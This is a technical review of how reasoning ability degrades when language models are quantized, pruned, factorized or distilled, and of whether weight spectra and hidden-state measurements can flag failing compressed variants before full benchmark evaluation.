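# Early warning of capability failure in compressed language models from their internal representations

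## What compression changes and what a monitor reads

Compressing a language model means making it smaller after training, so that it needs less memory, costs less to run, or fits on a laptop. Most compression methods have an adjustable setting, such as how many bits to keep or how many weights to remove. No one value suits every model, so developers try several. A developer with twenty compressed versions of one model then has to find out which can still reason. All twenty may write fluent English, but some may no longer be able to carry a calculation through ten steps. The direct way to find those is to have every version write out long solutions to hundreds of problems and then mark the answers. Lin and Sun (2026) call this checking a new bottleneck in deployment in *PRISM*, since one base model now comes with dozens of versions.

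In this report, the original is the uncompressed model and a variant is a compressed version of it. Both consist of stored numbers called weights, and running them on text produces further numbers called hidden states. If damage to reasoning is detectable in these numbers, the developer can save time by discarding the bad variants before scoring any answers. A representation monitor is a measurement of weights or hidden states used this way. Behavioural evaluation means running the model on tasks and scoring what it writes.

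### What each method does to the numbers

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. In a worked example from ngrok's *Quantization from the ground up*, a guide for software developers, Sam Rose converts six weights, including −0.89, 0.16 and 0.08, into 4-bit integers between −7 and 7. Dividing the largest absolute value, 0.89, by 7 gives a scale factor of about 0.127. Rose divides each weight by this scale and rounds the result to get the stored integer, then multiplies the integer by the scale to recover an approximate weight. The −0.89 is recovered exactly, but 0.16 and 0.08 both become 0.127, so the difference between them is lost to the rest of the model. Large weights cause most of the rounding error because they set the scale. When Rose adds a single outlier of 10 to the list, the four smallest weights all round to zero. Practical quantizers therefore give each block of roughly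 32 to 256 weights its own scale. Some also round the activations, the intermediate values the model computes as it runs. A label such as W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

Pruning sets weights to zero or deletes them. Unstructured pruning removes the individual weights with the lowest importance scores. Wanda, a widely used method, computes this score by multiplying a weight's magnitude by the size of the activations that reach it. Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns or layers. This leaves smaller matrices that ordinary hardware can run faster, but it usually lowers quality more than unstructured pruning does.

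Low-rank compression replaces an $m \times n$ weight matrix with the product of an $m \times k$ and a $k \times n$ matrix. A 4096 × 4096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers; with $k = 1024$, the two factors together hold half that. The standard method, truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), keeps the $k$ directions in which the matrix acts most strongly.

Knowledge distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs or internal representations of the original. According to *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), developers often prune a model first and then use distillation to repair it. The extra training matters for monitoring because it changes the remaining weights. A narrower student also has shorter hidden states, whose entries no longer correspond one to one with the original's. Developers can also combine methods, and *Compression Trinity* (2026) treats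 hybrids of pruning, quantization and low-rank factors as a promising route to high compression.

Truncated SVD minimizes the error in the weights. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) describes newer variants that minimize the error in a layer's output on sample text. Neither calculation includes whether the model's final answer is right, and none of these compression procedures specifically targets reasoning. Compression also harms some abilities more than others. In tests by von Rad and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B kept about 84% of its knowledge score and 40% of its reasoning score after Wanda pruned half its weights.

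### A token's path through the model

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. $d$ was 512 in the first transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and is typically 4096 in today's 8-billion-parameter models. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, or layers, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which transforms the vector at its own position. Each part adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. The vector's value after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer.

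The output head follows the last layer. It is a single matrix that turns the final hidden state into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities that sum to one, which the model uses to pick the next token.

A monitor can measure a model's weights, its hidden states, or its output logits and probabilities. The weights are available before the model is run. Hidden states exist only once the model has processed some text, but a monitor can then read them at any layer and any token. Logits and probabilities come last, and measuring them is close to behavioural evaluation, since the probability of the right token is a good predictor of what the model would write.

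The head is a linear map, so any change in the final hidden state passes to the logits through one matrix multiplication, as Lin and Sun stress. Some changes are harmless, since a shift that raises all the logits by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged. It therefore helps to use "drift" for any measured difference between original and variant, and to ask separately whether it does damage. Compression can also change the head itself. Of the quantization families that Lin and Sun tested, GGUF (a file format popular for running models on personal computers) rounds the head along with everything else, while GPTQ and BitsAndBytes do not round it. A GGUF variant could in principle have the same hidden states as the original and still assign the wrong probabilities.

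### Fixed text and generated text

The developer has to choose the text that produces the hidden states. The option that takes less compute is teacher forcing, which began as a training technique. The model always predicts the next word from the correct history, never from its own earlier guesses (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). To use this on a variant, the developer feeds in a fixed reference text, such as a worked solution to a maths problem, and records the probability that the variant gives to each actual next token. Each position depends only on earlier tokens, which are all known in advance, so the model can process every position in parallel in a single forward pass.

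The usual score for such a pass is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. In one of Rose's examples, Qwen3.5 9B gives "4" a probability of 92.3% after "The answer to 2 + 2 is", for a loss of 0.08. The loss gap is the difference in average loss between the original and the variant on the same text. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. On a standard sample of Wikipedia text, ngrok reports a perplexity of 8.19 for the original Qwen model, 8.71 for a 4-bit variant and 66.1 for a 2-bit variant. The variants' loss gaps are therefore about 0.06 and 2.1.

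During generation, the model instead picks a token, appends it to the context, and runs again to pick the next. A thousand-token solution therefore takes a thousand sequential steps, which is slower than a teacher-forced pass. A bad guess at token 50 also affects everything generated after it, because it stays in the context. In a teacher-forced pass, the same guess has no consequences, because the model predicts token 51 from the correct text.

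Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making an unrecoverable error at each token. About 37% of its thousand-token solutions would then contain no such error. If compression doubles the chance to two in a thousand, the share falls to about 14%, yet a change that rare could easily go unnoticed in a loss averaged over the whole text. A compressed variant can therefore score well when predicting the tokens of an existing solution but fail when it has to write its own. These numbers are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

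### Summarizing a spectrum

Many monitors summarize a large matrix by its singular values. A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ are the stretch factors along a particular set of perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. For hidden states, which form a collection of vectors with one per token, monitors use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which measure how much the vectors vary along each principal direction. Either list is called a spectrum, and it is steep when a few directions account for most of the stretching or variance.

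Two summaries of steepness come up again and again. For a weight matrix $W$, Xu defines them as

$$\rho_s(W) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}, \qquad \rho_{\text{eff}}(W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \quad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The first is the stable rank, and the second is the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the normalized spectrum. When all the nonzero singular values are the same, both ranks equal the number of those values, so both equal 1 when only one singular value is nonzero.

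Stable rank mostly reflects how dominant a matrix's top direction is, while effective rank gives much more weight to the tail. For example, a matrix with singular values (4, 2, 1, 1) has squares that sum to 22, and the largest square is 16, so its stable rank is 22/16 = 1.375. By this measure the matrix is nearly one-dimensional. The normalized singular values are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and their entropy is about 1.213, so the effective rank is e^1.213, or about 3.36, which is most of the matrix's four dimensions. Compressing the matrix by dropping its two smallest directions removes 2/22, or 9%, of the summed squares. This lowers the stable rank only slightly, to 1.25, but reduces the effective rank to 1.89.

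Effective rank depends on whether one normalizes the singular values or their squares, and the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix behave like the squares. In the same example, normalizing the squares (16, 4, 1, 1) gives an effective rank of about 2.28. Comparing figures from two papers makes sense only after checking which convention each one follows.

### Scoring the monitor

Spearman correlation measures how closely the monitor's ranking of the variants matches their ranking by real performance. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen failing variant gets a worse score than a randomly chosen working one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A false alarm is a warning about a variant that works, and a miss is a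 failure to warn about one that doesn't.

A high correlation can overstate how useful a monitor is. If a monitor ranks the developer's twenty variants perfectly, except that it reverses the order of five neighbours in the middle, the Spearman correlation is still 0.97. But if the line between usable and broken variants runs through those five, the monitor misleads the developer about the only variants they needed help with. The correlation is high because the monitor can tell 8-bit variants from 2-bit ones, which is rarely difficult.

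The numbers of false alarms and misses also depend on the threshold, the score at which the monitor raises a warning. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results makes any monitor look better than it is. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) choose it beforehand. They set a limit on false alarms, for example 5% of healthy cases, find the lowest threshold that stays within the limit on one dataset, and then count alarms on another.

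### What "early" means

Researchers use "early warning" for measurements made at different times. A forecast is made before compression. Xu proposes a "predict-then-compress" workflow, in which the developer computes a statistic from the original model's weights, estimates how much each planned compression setting would reduce accuracy, and builds only the promising variants. The estimate still depends on testing, because the formula that converts the statistic into an expected accuracy loss is derived from models that have already been compressed and evaluated.

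A screen comes after compression and before task testing. It uses a teacher-forced pass of the compressed variant over a few reference texts to determine whether a full evaluation is worthwhile. Lin and Sun built PRISM for this purpose. It ranks finished variants without having them generate text.

A live warning comes while the model is writing an answer, before the error appears. De Negri and colleagues train a small linear classifier on the hidden state at each generated token, and it raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. They count the alarm as a warning only if it precedes the onset, the first token of the failure. Their case study of ordinary chat models that fall into endless repetition shows why this condition is necessary. Every looping answer ran to the length limit, so a rule that raises an alarm only at the last permitted token reached an almost perfect AUROC, even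 though the alarm came too late to prevent the repetition.

A forecast or a screen assesses a whole compressed variant, so a false alarm leads the developer to reject a usable model. A live warning applies to a single answer, so a false alarm interrupts an answer that was sound. Error rates measured for live warnings therefore don't apply to forecasts or screens, and vice versa.

Some papers also use "earlier" to mean at a lower level of damage, rather than sooner in time. In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) added random noise at 51 strengths to 26 sentence-embedding models (models that turn a sentence into a single vector) and compared several measures of how far the representations had moved. Raju's own measure, Shesha, crossed a 5% mark at an average noise level of 0.123, and an older one, CKA, crossed it at 0.136. Raju reports this as earlier warning, but it means that Shesha was more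 sensitive to the noise, which depends partly on how steeply each measure's scale rises. For a developer who already has a compressed variant, the amount of damage is fixed, and the measurement saves time only if it finishes before the task tests would have.

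## How compressed models lose the ability to reason

Compressed models tend to fail first on long written answers and keep more of their score on multiple-choice questions. Early warning therefore matters most for variants whose multiple-choice results still look normal.

### Short answers outlast written solutions

Von Rad and colleagues made the broadest comparison, applying seven techniques (two for pruning, three for quantization, two for distillation) and testing the results on more than 40 datasets. They report retention, the compressed model's accuracy divided by the original's, averaged over several benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ kept 99.9% of its knowledge score and 81% of its reasoning score. Minitron-Depth, which Nvidia made by removing half of the same model's layers and retraining the rest by distillation, kept 92% of the knowledge score and 47% of the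 reasoning score. Qwen-2.5-7B lost less, and its GPTQ version kept 99% of both scores.

These ratios can overstate how much ability survives, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. Wanda pruning cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, from 61.4% to 40.6%. That is 66% retention, but guessing alone would score 25%, and the model kept only 43% of its margin above that. The reasoning score has the same flaw because it includes GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions. The pruned variant scored 23.3% there, which is no better than guessing but counts as 70% retention. On the two benchmarks that require a written solution, GSM8K (primary-school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder problems), the variant kept only a quarter of the original model's accuracy. Pruning therefore harmed knowledge more than the 66% figure suggests,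 and harmed written reasoning even more. Guessing doesn't explain the gap between knowledge and reasoning in the GPTQ variant, whose MMLU score stayed at 61.4% while its MATH-500 score fell from 30.2% to 19.8%.

Two variants made with the same method and setting can also differ a lot. Pruning methods use a sample of text, called calibration data, to determine which weights matter. When von Rad and colleagues replaced the usual web text with maths and science questions, some of them from GSM8K, the GSM8K score of a pruned Llama-3.1-8B rose from 36.9% to 55%. The same change did not significantly help quantized models.

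*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) concludes that pruning harms knowledge more than reasoning, which seems to contradict the previous finding. Its knowledge test was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, and the model received no source text or answer options. The two findings are compatible if the subject of a question matters less than whether the model has to produce the answer or only recognize it.

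Task difficulty also matters. Zhang and colleagues pruned R1-Distill-Llama, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, by increasing amounts and ran each variant once on four benchmarks. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, FOLIO tests formal logic, and Temporal Sequences asks when an event could have happened. The scores are percentages.

| Weights removed | AIME 2024 | MuSiQue (exact match) | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
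|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 13.0 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| 30% | 63.3 | 14.0 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| 40% | 56.7 | 6.0 | 73.9 | 98.8 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 6.0 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |

At 60%, the model can no longer solve any competition problems, but a developer who tested it only on Temporal Sequences would see a loss of about four points.

Quantization produces the same pattern. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Rounding a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's weights, activations and KV cache (the stored results from earlier tokens) to 4 bits each lowered its GSM8K score only slightly, from 91.4% to 90.8%. Its score fell from 94.6% to 82.8% on MATH-500 and from 45% to 25% on a set of 120 AIME problems. Its score on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice test, rose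 slightly.

Liu and colleagues classed a loss of up to one point as lossless and a loss of three or more as risky. Rounding everything to 8 bits was lossless for every model, and rounding only the weights to 4 bits was nearly so. With 3-bit weights, the average loss was about three points for a 32-billion-parameter model and more than ten for the smallest model. Training history may also matter, though the evidence comes from only two models. At 3 bits, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on the AIME problems, while a model of the same size that had learned from a stronger model's outputs lost 10.

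### Bit width and fluency as warning signs

The bit width at which quality collapses keeps changing, so developers can't replace monitoring with a rule to avoid low bit widths. *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, August 2026) compared several variants of a current open model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out as an agent on a command line, the 4-bit variant matched the original while taking up 17 GB instead of 55. The 2-bit variant did noticeably worse than the original on Terminal-Bench and slightly worse on GPQA Diamond, but just as well on IFBench, a test of following instructions. It also wrote about a quarter more text than the original on the Terminal-Bench tasks that both solved. The 1-bit variant scored at around chance on GPQA Diamond, and did worse when allowed to reason for longer.

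The labels are also misleading. Judging by the file sizes, these 4-bit, 2-bit and 1-bit variants average about 5, 3.1 and 1.8 bits per weight, partly because this kind of quantization keeps the more sensitive weights at higher precision. FriendliAI's model card, *Qwen3.8 27B 3Bit GSQ*, lists a 3-bit variant of the same model that matches the original on AIME 2025 and scores 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, compared with the original's 89.9%. Those figures come from a single run, and both models solved every AIME problem, so that test was too easy to reveal a small loss. Even so, 3 bits seems usable for this model, though it was risky for the models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2025.

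Fluent text is not a reliable sign that a model can still reason, either. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from three models. Removing certain layers from Qwen and Llama sharply lowered their maths and coding scores but left the text largely intact. Removing layer 24 from Mistral made its output far more repetitive without lowering its scores, because the model gave a valid answer before it started to ramble. An alarm based on repetition would have missed the damage in Qwen and Llama and given a false warning for Mistral.

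The models often failed at something elementary. Shrestha and colleagues gave them 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Llama got many more of these sums wrong after a layer near the middle was removed, even though the test requires no long chain of steps. Qwen without layer 23 wrote code with many more unbalanced parentheses. Some failures in long solutions therefore start with errors in a basic skill that can be tested in a single forward pass.

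Retraining only partly repairs this. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned them on answers written by the unpruned originals. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original accuracy on classification benchmarks but only 63% on generative ones. The researchers then made recovery easier by training every weight on solutions to GSM8K's own practice problems. Llama's accuracy on the test problems rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and Mistral 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. The researchers do not conclude that full recovery is impossible, but a developer who prunes and then retrains a model can easily end up with one that passes the classification tests and fails at reasoning.

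### Noisy computation and broken computation

*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways quantized models can fail. In signal degradation, the quantized model performs the same computation as the original, but with noise. In computation collapse, key components stop working and the information is lost in the early layers.

Zhou and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and simple factual sentences, such as "The capital of [X] is". They started from 7,777 facts that the original model completed correctly. A 4-bit GPTQ variant got 2,116 of them wrong, and a 2-bit variant got essentially all of them wrong. To locate the failures, they used the logit lens, which applies the output head to a hidden state from a middle layer as if it were the last one. In the 4-bit variant, the correct answer gained probability in the middle and late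 layers even for facts the model got wrong. For those facts, another token then overtook the correct answer, which usually stayed in the top five. In the 2-bit variant, the correct answer never emerged at any layer and ended up ranked thousands of places down.

Activation patching tests whether the rest of the network still works. The researchers run the original and the variant on the same sentence. They copy the original's hidden state at one layer and one token into the variant, let the variant finish the computation, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. In the 4-bit variant, patching worked best at an early layer, on the last token of the subject (the end of the country's name, for example). This substantially restored the answer, so the later layers could still use good information. The same patching did not restore the answer in the 2-bit variant.

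Zeroing ablation sets one hidden state to zero and measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls. The 4-bit variant depended on the same tokens and layers as the original, but more weakly, while the 2-bit variant showed no clear dependence on any. This is weaker evidence of collapse than the patching result, because the 2-bit variant gave the correct answer almost no probability to begin with, so ablation could barely lower it.

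Measurements of individual components agree with the patching result. In each feedforward block, a gate determines which internal neurons are active, mainly by the sign of the gate's input. In the 2-bit variant, more than 30% of these signs were wrong, and the set of most active neurons had almost no overlap with the original model's.

The two kinds of failure also responded differently to repair. Zhou and colleagues tested repairs to the 4-bit variant on facts it had gotten wrong, so its starting score was 0%. Keeping the first two layers at 8 bits recovered 68% of these facts, and then amplifying the logits from whichever layer was most confident raised the score to 75%. AWQ, another 4-bit method, got 28% of the same facts right without any repair. Some of the missed facts were evidently near misses that almost any change in the rounding might have corrected, but the repair recovered many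 more.

Nothing comparable worked at 2 bits, neither extra precision for sensitive weights nor EoRA, which adds a low-rank correction to the quantized weights. Quantizing just the first two layers to 2 bits, with the other 30 at full precision, cut accuracy from 100% to 42% on the facts that the 4-bit variant had handled correctly.

Collapse should be easy for a monitor to detect because so many internal measurements change at once, but this is also when a developer least needs a monitor, since a few test questions would reveal the problem. Signal degradation is harder to detect, and it can be severe. When Zhou and colleagues ran the same model on GSM8K, it scored 56.8% at full precision, 51.3% at 4 bits, 10.2% at 3 bits and 1.0% at 2 bits. Despite the 3-bit variant's low score, its hidden states in the deeper layers still varied along many of the same directions as the original's. This was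 also true of the 4-bit variant, but not of the 2-bit variant. A monitor that recognizes only collapse would therefore miss the 3-bit variant's failure. Zhou and colleagues based their diagnosis on factual recall, and they leave open how the two modes appear in complex reasoning.

### How a small error becomes a wrong answer

*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how a pruned model can stay close to the original internally and still write nonsense. Removing eight attention layers from Mistral-7B barely changed its MMLU score (from 62.1% to 62.0%) but lowered its GSM8K score from 48.4% to 36.2%. Removing eight feedforward layers instead lowered MMLU only to 59.1%, but GSM8K fell to zero.

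To trace the damage from pruning, researchers ran Qwen-2.5-7B on a prompt and replaced a single layer with its pruned version. They compared the layer's outputs, called hidden states, before and after pruning using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They then passed both sets of hidden states through the output head to get logits, and through the softmax to get probabilities, and compared those in the same way. The hidden states and logits remained very similar at every layer except the first and last, but the probabilities often did not.

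The mathematics shows why. Suppose that pruning changes the hidden state $h$ by $\Delta h$ and the logits $z$ by $\Delta z$, and so turns the probabilities $p$ into $q$. For small changes, He and colleagues derive

$$1-\cos(h,\,h+\Delta h)\approx\frac{\|\Delta h_\perp\|^2}{2\|h\|^2},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)}{2T^2}.$$

Here $\Delta h_\perp$ is the part of the change at right angles to $h$, and $T$ is the sampling temperature, usually about 1. The KL divergence measures how much $q$ differs from $p$. $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability.

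The second formula follows from the softmax in a few lines. The new probability of token $i$ is $p_i e^{\Delta z_i/T}$ divided by the average of $e^{\Delta z/T}$ under $p$. Taking the logarithm of $p_i/q_i$ and averaging over tokens gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{\Delta z/T}\right]-\tfrac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta z].$$

Expanding this to second order leaves only the variance, which is zero in the harmless case of an equal shift in every logit.

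The important difference between the two formulas is that cosine similarity divides the error by the squared length of the whole vector, and the KL divergence does not. A moderate error in a long vector may therefore have little effect on cosine similarity. The KL divergence depends mostly on the few tokens that were already likely.

A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show the effect. Logits of 20 and 19 give probabilities of 73% and 27%. If compression lowers the first logit by 1 and raises the second by 1, the probabilities swap and the model prefers the other token. The logit vectors (20, 19) and (19, 20) still have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but the cosine similarity of the probability vectors is only 0.65.

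He and colleagues describe this as the softmax amplifying the damage, which fairly describes the similarity scores. But the final hidden state fully determines the probabilities, so the damage must already be present in it, and cosine similarity gives it little weight. A measure that concentrates on the directions that affect likely tokens could therefore work better on the same hidden states.

Errors build up during generation because wrong tokens stay in the context and attention also brings in errors stored with earlier tokens. He et al. tracked this in a Qwen variant with eight attention layers removed, which still did about as well as the original on multiple-choice and similar tests. At the first generated token, the variant's hidden states, logits and probabilities were all close to the original's, but at later tokens all three were clearly less similar. When asked for the total of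 48 hair clips and half as many again, variants missing four layers correctly answered 72, while the variant missing eight soon broke down into strings of digits and symbols.

A multiple-choice test avoids most of this because it uses only the first step and compares only the few tokens that stand for the options. In the examples that He and colleagues examined, the probabilities of these option tokens shifted less than those of the most likely tokens, and the order of the options often stayed the same.

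Hidden states can therefore look normal in a model whose long answers fail, especially if the monitor reads only the prompt. Reading later tokens only partly solves this, because by then the two models' states differ partly as a result of their different texts. In the same study, one quantized variant's KL divergence from the original stayed nearly flat at first and then jumped, mainly because the model had already answered the question and was producing redundant text. A monitor with a threshold on KL divergence would have raised a false alarm.

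### Which components matter most

Monitoring would be easier if the damage always appeared in the same place. Zhang and colleagues looked for such a place in reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They had GPT-4o mark passages where a model backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tried an example or brought in knowledge. For each behaviour and weight matrix, they took the average activation in the marked passages and subtracted the average over all the model's outputs to get a direction associated with that behaviour. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly a shift in that direction would affect the model's loss on the passages, and treated matrices with larger effects as more important.

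In both the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the top-ranked matrix was the last layer's up projection, which expands the hidden state at the start of the feedforward part. Zhang and colleagues checked this on Llama by rounding only that matrix to 3 bits. It holds 0.7% of the weights, but average accuracy on AIME, FOLIO and Temporal Sequences fell from 65.2% to 48.9%. They also restored the last layer's feedforward matrices, about 2% of all weights, to 16 bits in a 3-bit AWQ variant, which raised average accuracy from 46.0% to 52.6%. Most of the loss remained, so most of the damage must come from rounding the other weights.

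Their own check also showed that the ranking badly underrated one matrix. The up projection in the first layer ranked last among the model's 32 up projections, yet rounding it to 3 bits lowered average accuracy to 50.5%, almost as far as rounding the top-ranked one. Of the five matrices tested, rounding this one reduced AIME accuracy the most, from 42.2% to 6.7%.

That result fits better with what Zhou and colleagues found for factual recall. They quantized models to 4 bits layer by layer from the bottom up and measured accuracy on the facts that the full 4-bit variant missed. In Llama and Mistral, accuracy dropped sharply within the first few layers, while in Qwen and Gemma it declined smoothly across the whole depth. The most sensitive matrices differed too. In Llama, rounding only the down projections, which shrink the vector back to its original size at the end of the feedforward block,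 did more harm than rounding the gate and up projections together. The two studies used different tasks and bit widths, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But a monitor that reads only one fixed location, such as the last layer, would need to be validated again for each model family and each kind of task.

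## Forecasting damage from the weights before compressing

The monitors that need the least compute measure every weight matrix without running the model, so the developer doesn't have to choose where to measure. The developer computes each matrix's singular values, summarizes them in a few numbers, and uses these to estimate how much a planned compression would reduce accuracy.

### Judging a model by its spectrum

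The idea comes from attempts to rate neural networks without any data. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) analysed hundreds of published models. For each weight matrix $W$, they took the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^\top W$, which are the squared singular values of $W$, and fitted a power law to the upper part of their distribution, where the density falls off as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. A small $\alpha$ means a heavy tail, with some directions far stronger than the typical one. Their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization holds that these strong directions arise as training builds correlations into the weights, so a better network should have a smaller $\alpha$.

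Their tool, WeightWatcher, computes $\alpha$ for each layer. They averaged it over the layers of 19 related image classifiers, counting layers with a larger top eigenvalue more heavily. This average ranked the models much as their test results did, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.89 in absolute value, compared with 0.79 for a simple measure of how large the weights were.

The evidence for language models is thinner. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) derives a score from the spectrum of the last layer alone. A lower score should mean a better model. Across six Qwen3.5 models of 2 to 397 billion parameters, the score's Spearman correlation with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was −0.77. Ranking six models at random would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in ten.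 Parameter count would probably rank these models about as well.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, argue that the spectrum does not determine quality. They replaced a trained network's weight matrices with random numbers, one matrix at a time, and measured the effect. In GPT2-Large, randomizing an attention layer's query, key and value weights lowered next-token accuracy only from 43.9% to 43.6% on average, even though the random weights had an average $\alpha$ of about 23, far outside the range of 2 to 6 that WeightWatcher treats as healthy. Conversely, about 17% of untrained 512 × 512 matrices fell inside the healthy range. Stable rank had a similar weakness, because its values for good and bad versions of GPT2-Large overlapped.

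The spectral measures did not distinguish layers that can tolerate a huge error from layers that can't, which is a difficulty for forecasting compression damage from a spectrum. It doesn't rule out such forecasting, because random replacement is not compression.

### Signatures that identify a model's relatives

Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, use power-law exponents mainly to trace which base model another model came from. They estimate the exponent of each weight matrix from the top half of its $n$ eigenvalues, sorted in ascending order, with $k = n/2$:

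$$\hat\alpha = 1+\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\left(\lambda_{n-i+1}/\lambda_{n-k}\right)}.$$

Multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change the exponent, which depends only on ratios of eigenvalues. A standard transformer block has seven weight matrices, so a model's signature is a table with seven exponents per layer. Two models count as similar if their exponents rise and fall at the same depths, as measured by Spearman correlation. This comparison matched 98% of 128 derived models to the correct base model out of eight.

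To predict a model's benchmark scores, the researchers averaged the known scores of the three models with the most similar signatures. In a pool of 499 models, the average error was 1.95 points on MMLU, where scores ran from 23 to 71, and 2.27 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. EmbedLLM, a method that runs each model on a set of prompts, had a larger error on MMLU (3.14) and a smaller one on ARC-Challenge (1.61). EmbedLLM took 2,633 seconds to measure a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 337 for the signature.

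Much of this accuracy probably comes from shared ancestry, since a fine-tuned model's nearest neighbours are often versions of the same base model with similar scores. Ancestry can't explain all of it, because the predictions also ranked fine-tuned models within two Llama families significantly better than chance in seven of eight tests.

The signature's stability makes it useful for tracing ancestry but poor at detecting damage. Adding random noise as large as the typical spread of the weights left Llama-2-7B's similarity to its original at 0.97. Pruning 30% or 50% of the weights gave 0.89, and pruning 70% gave 0.40. The first LLaMA-7B, which Meta trained separately, scored 0.92, higher than Llama-2 with 30% of its own weights pruned. A signature that stays the same between 30% and 50% pruning would miss a loss like the one Zhang, Kwek and colleagues measured in a different model, whose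 AIME score more than halved over that range.

### A formula for low-rank compression

Xu takes on the forecasting problem directly, for low-rank compression only. The study covers five Qwen3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) and five Gemma3 models (270 million to 27 billion). Xu compressed the attention matrices, the feedforward matrices or both, keeping between 10% and 90% of their parameters, and used four methods:

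- Vanilla SVD truncates every matrix by the same proportion.
- ASVD first scales each input channel by its typical activation. It then keeps more directions in the layers where truncation raises perplexity most.
- A variant of ASVD uses stable rank instead of perplexity to decide how many directions each layer keeps.
- SVD-LLM truncates uniformly and then adjusts the factors to reproduce the layer's output on sample text.

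The accuracy figures come from six tasks: ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation), PIQA (everyday physics) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

Xu then searched for a formula that predicts the loss. Xu tried 42 templates, each a linear regression on at most three terms built from quantities such as model size, the fraction of parameters kept, and the average stable or effective rank. Xu also ran a genetic search, which mutates and recombines formulas and keeps the ones that fit best. To test a formula, Xu fitted it to all the results but one, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for every result. The leave-one-out correlation is the correlation between these predictions and the actual results.

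The formula that Xu recommends is

$$\text{predicted loss} = a + b\,\gamma\,\bar\rho_s,$$

where $\gamma$ is the compression ratio and $\bar\rho_s$ is the mean stable rank, with larger matrices counting for more. The table gives the best leave-one-out correlation that any formula achieved for accuracy.

| Method | Attention compressed | Feedforward compressed | Both compressed | All results pooled |
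|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla SVD | 0.465 | 0.298 | 0.718 | 0.280 |
| ASVD | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.823 | 0.773 |
| ASVD with stable ranks | 0.560 | 0.542 | 0.227 | 0.441 |
| SVD-LLM | 0.536 | 0.756 | 0.286 | 0.674 |

Xu's abstract reports 0.890 and 0.839, the two highest figures in the table. The first three columns average 0.58. Perplexity was harder to predict. Its best pooled correlation was 0.093, although one combination (feedforward layers under SVD-LLM) reached 0.736.

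Both high correlations come from ASVD, which runs the model on text to measure each layer's sensitivity. The forecast uses only the weights, but a developer using ASVD still has to run the model before compressing it. When ASVD took its ranks from the weights alone, the correlations fell to 0.560 and 0.542.

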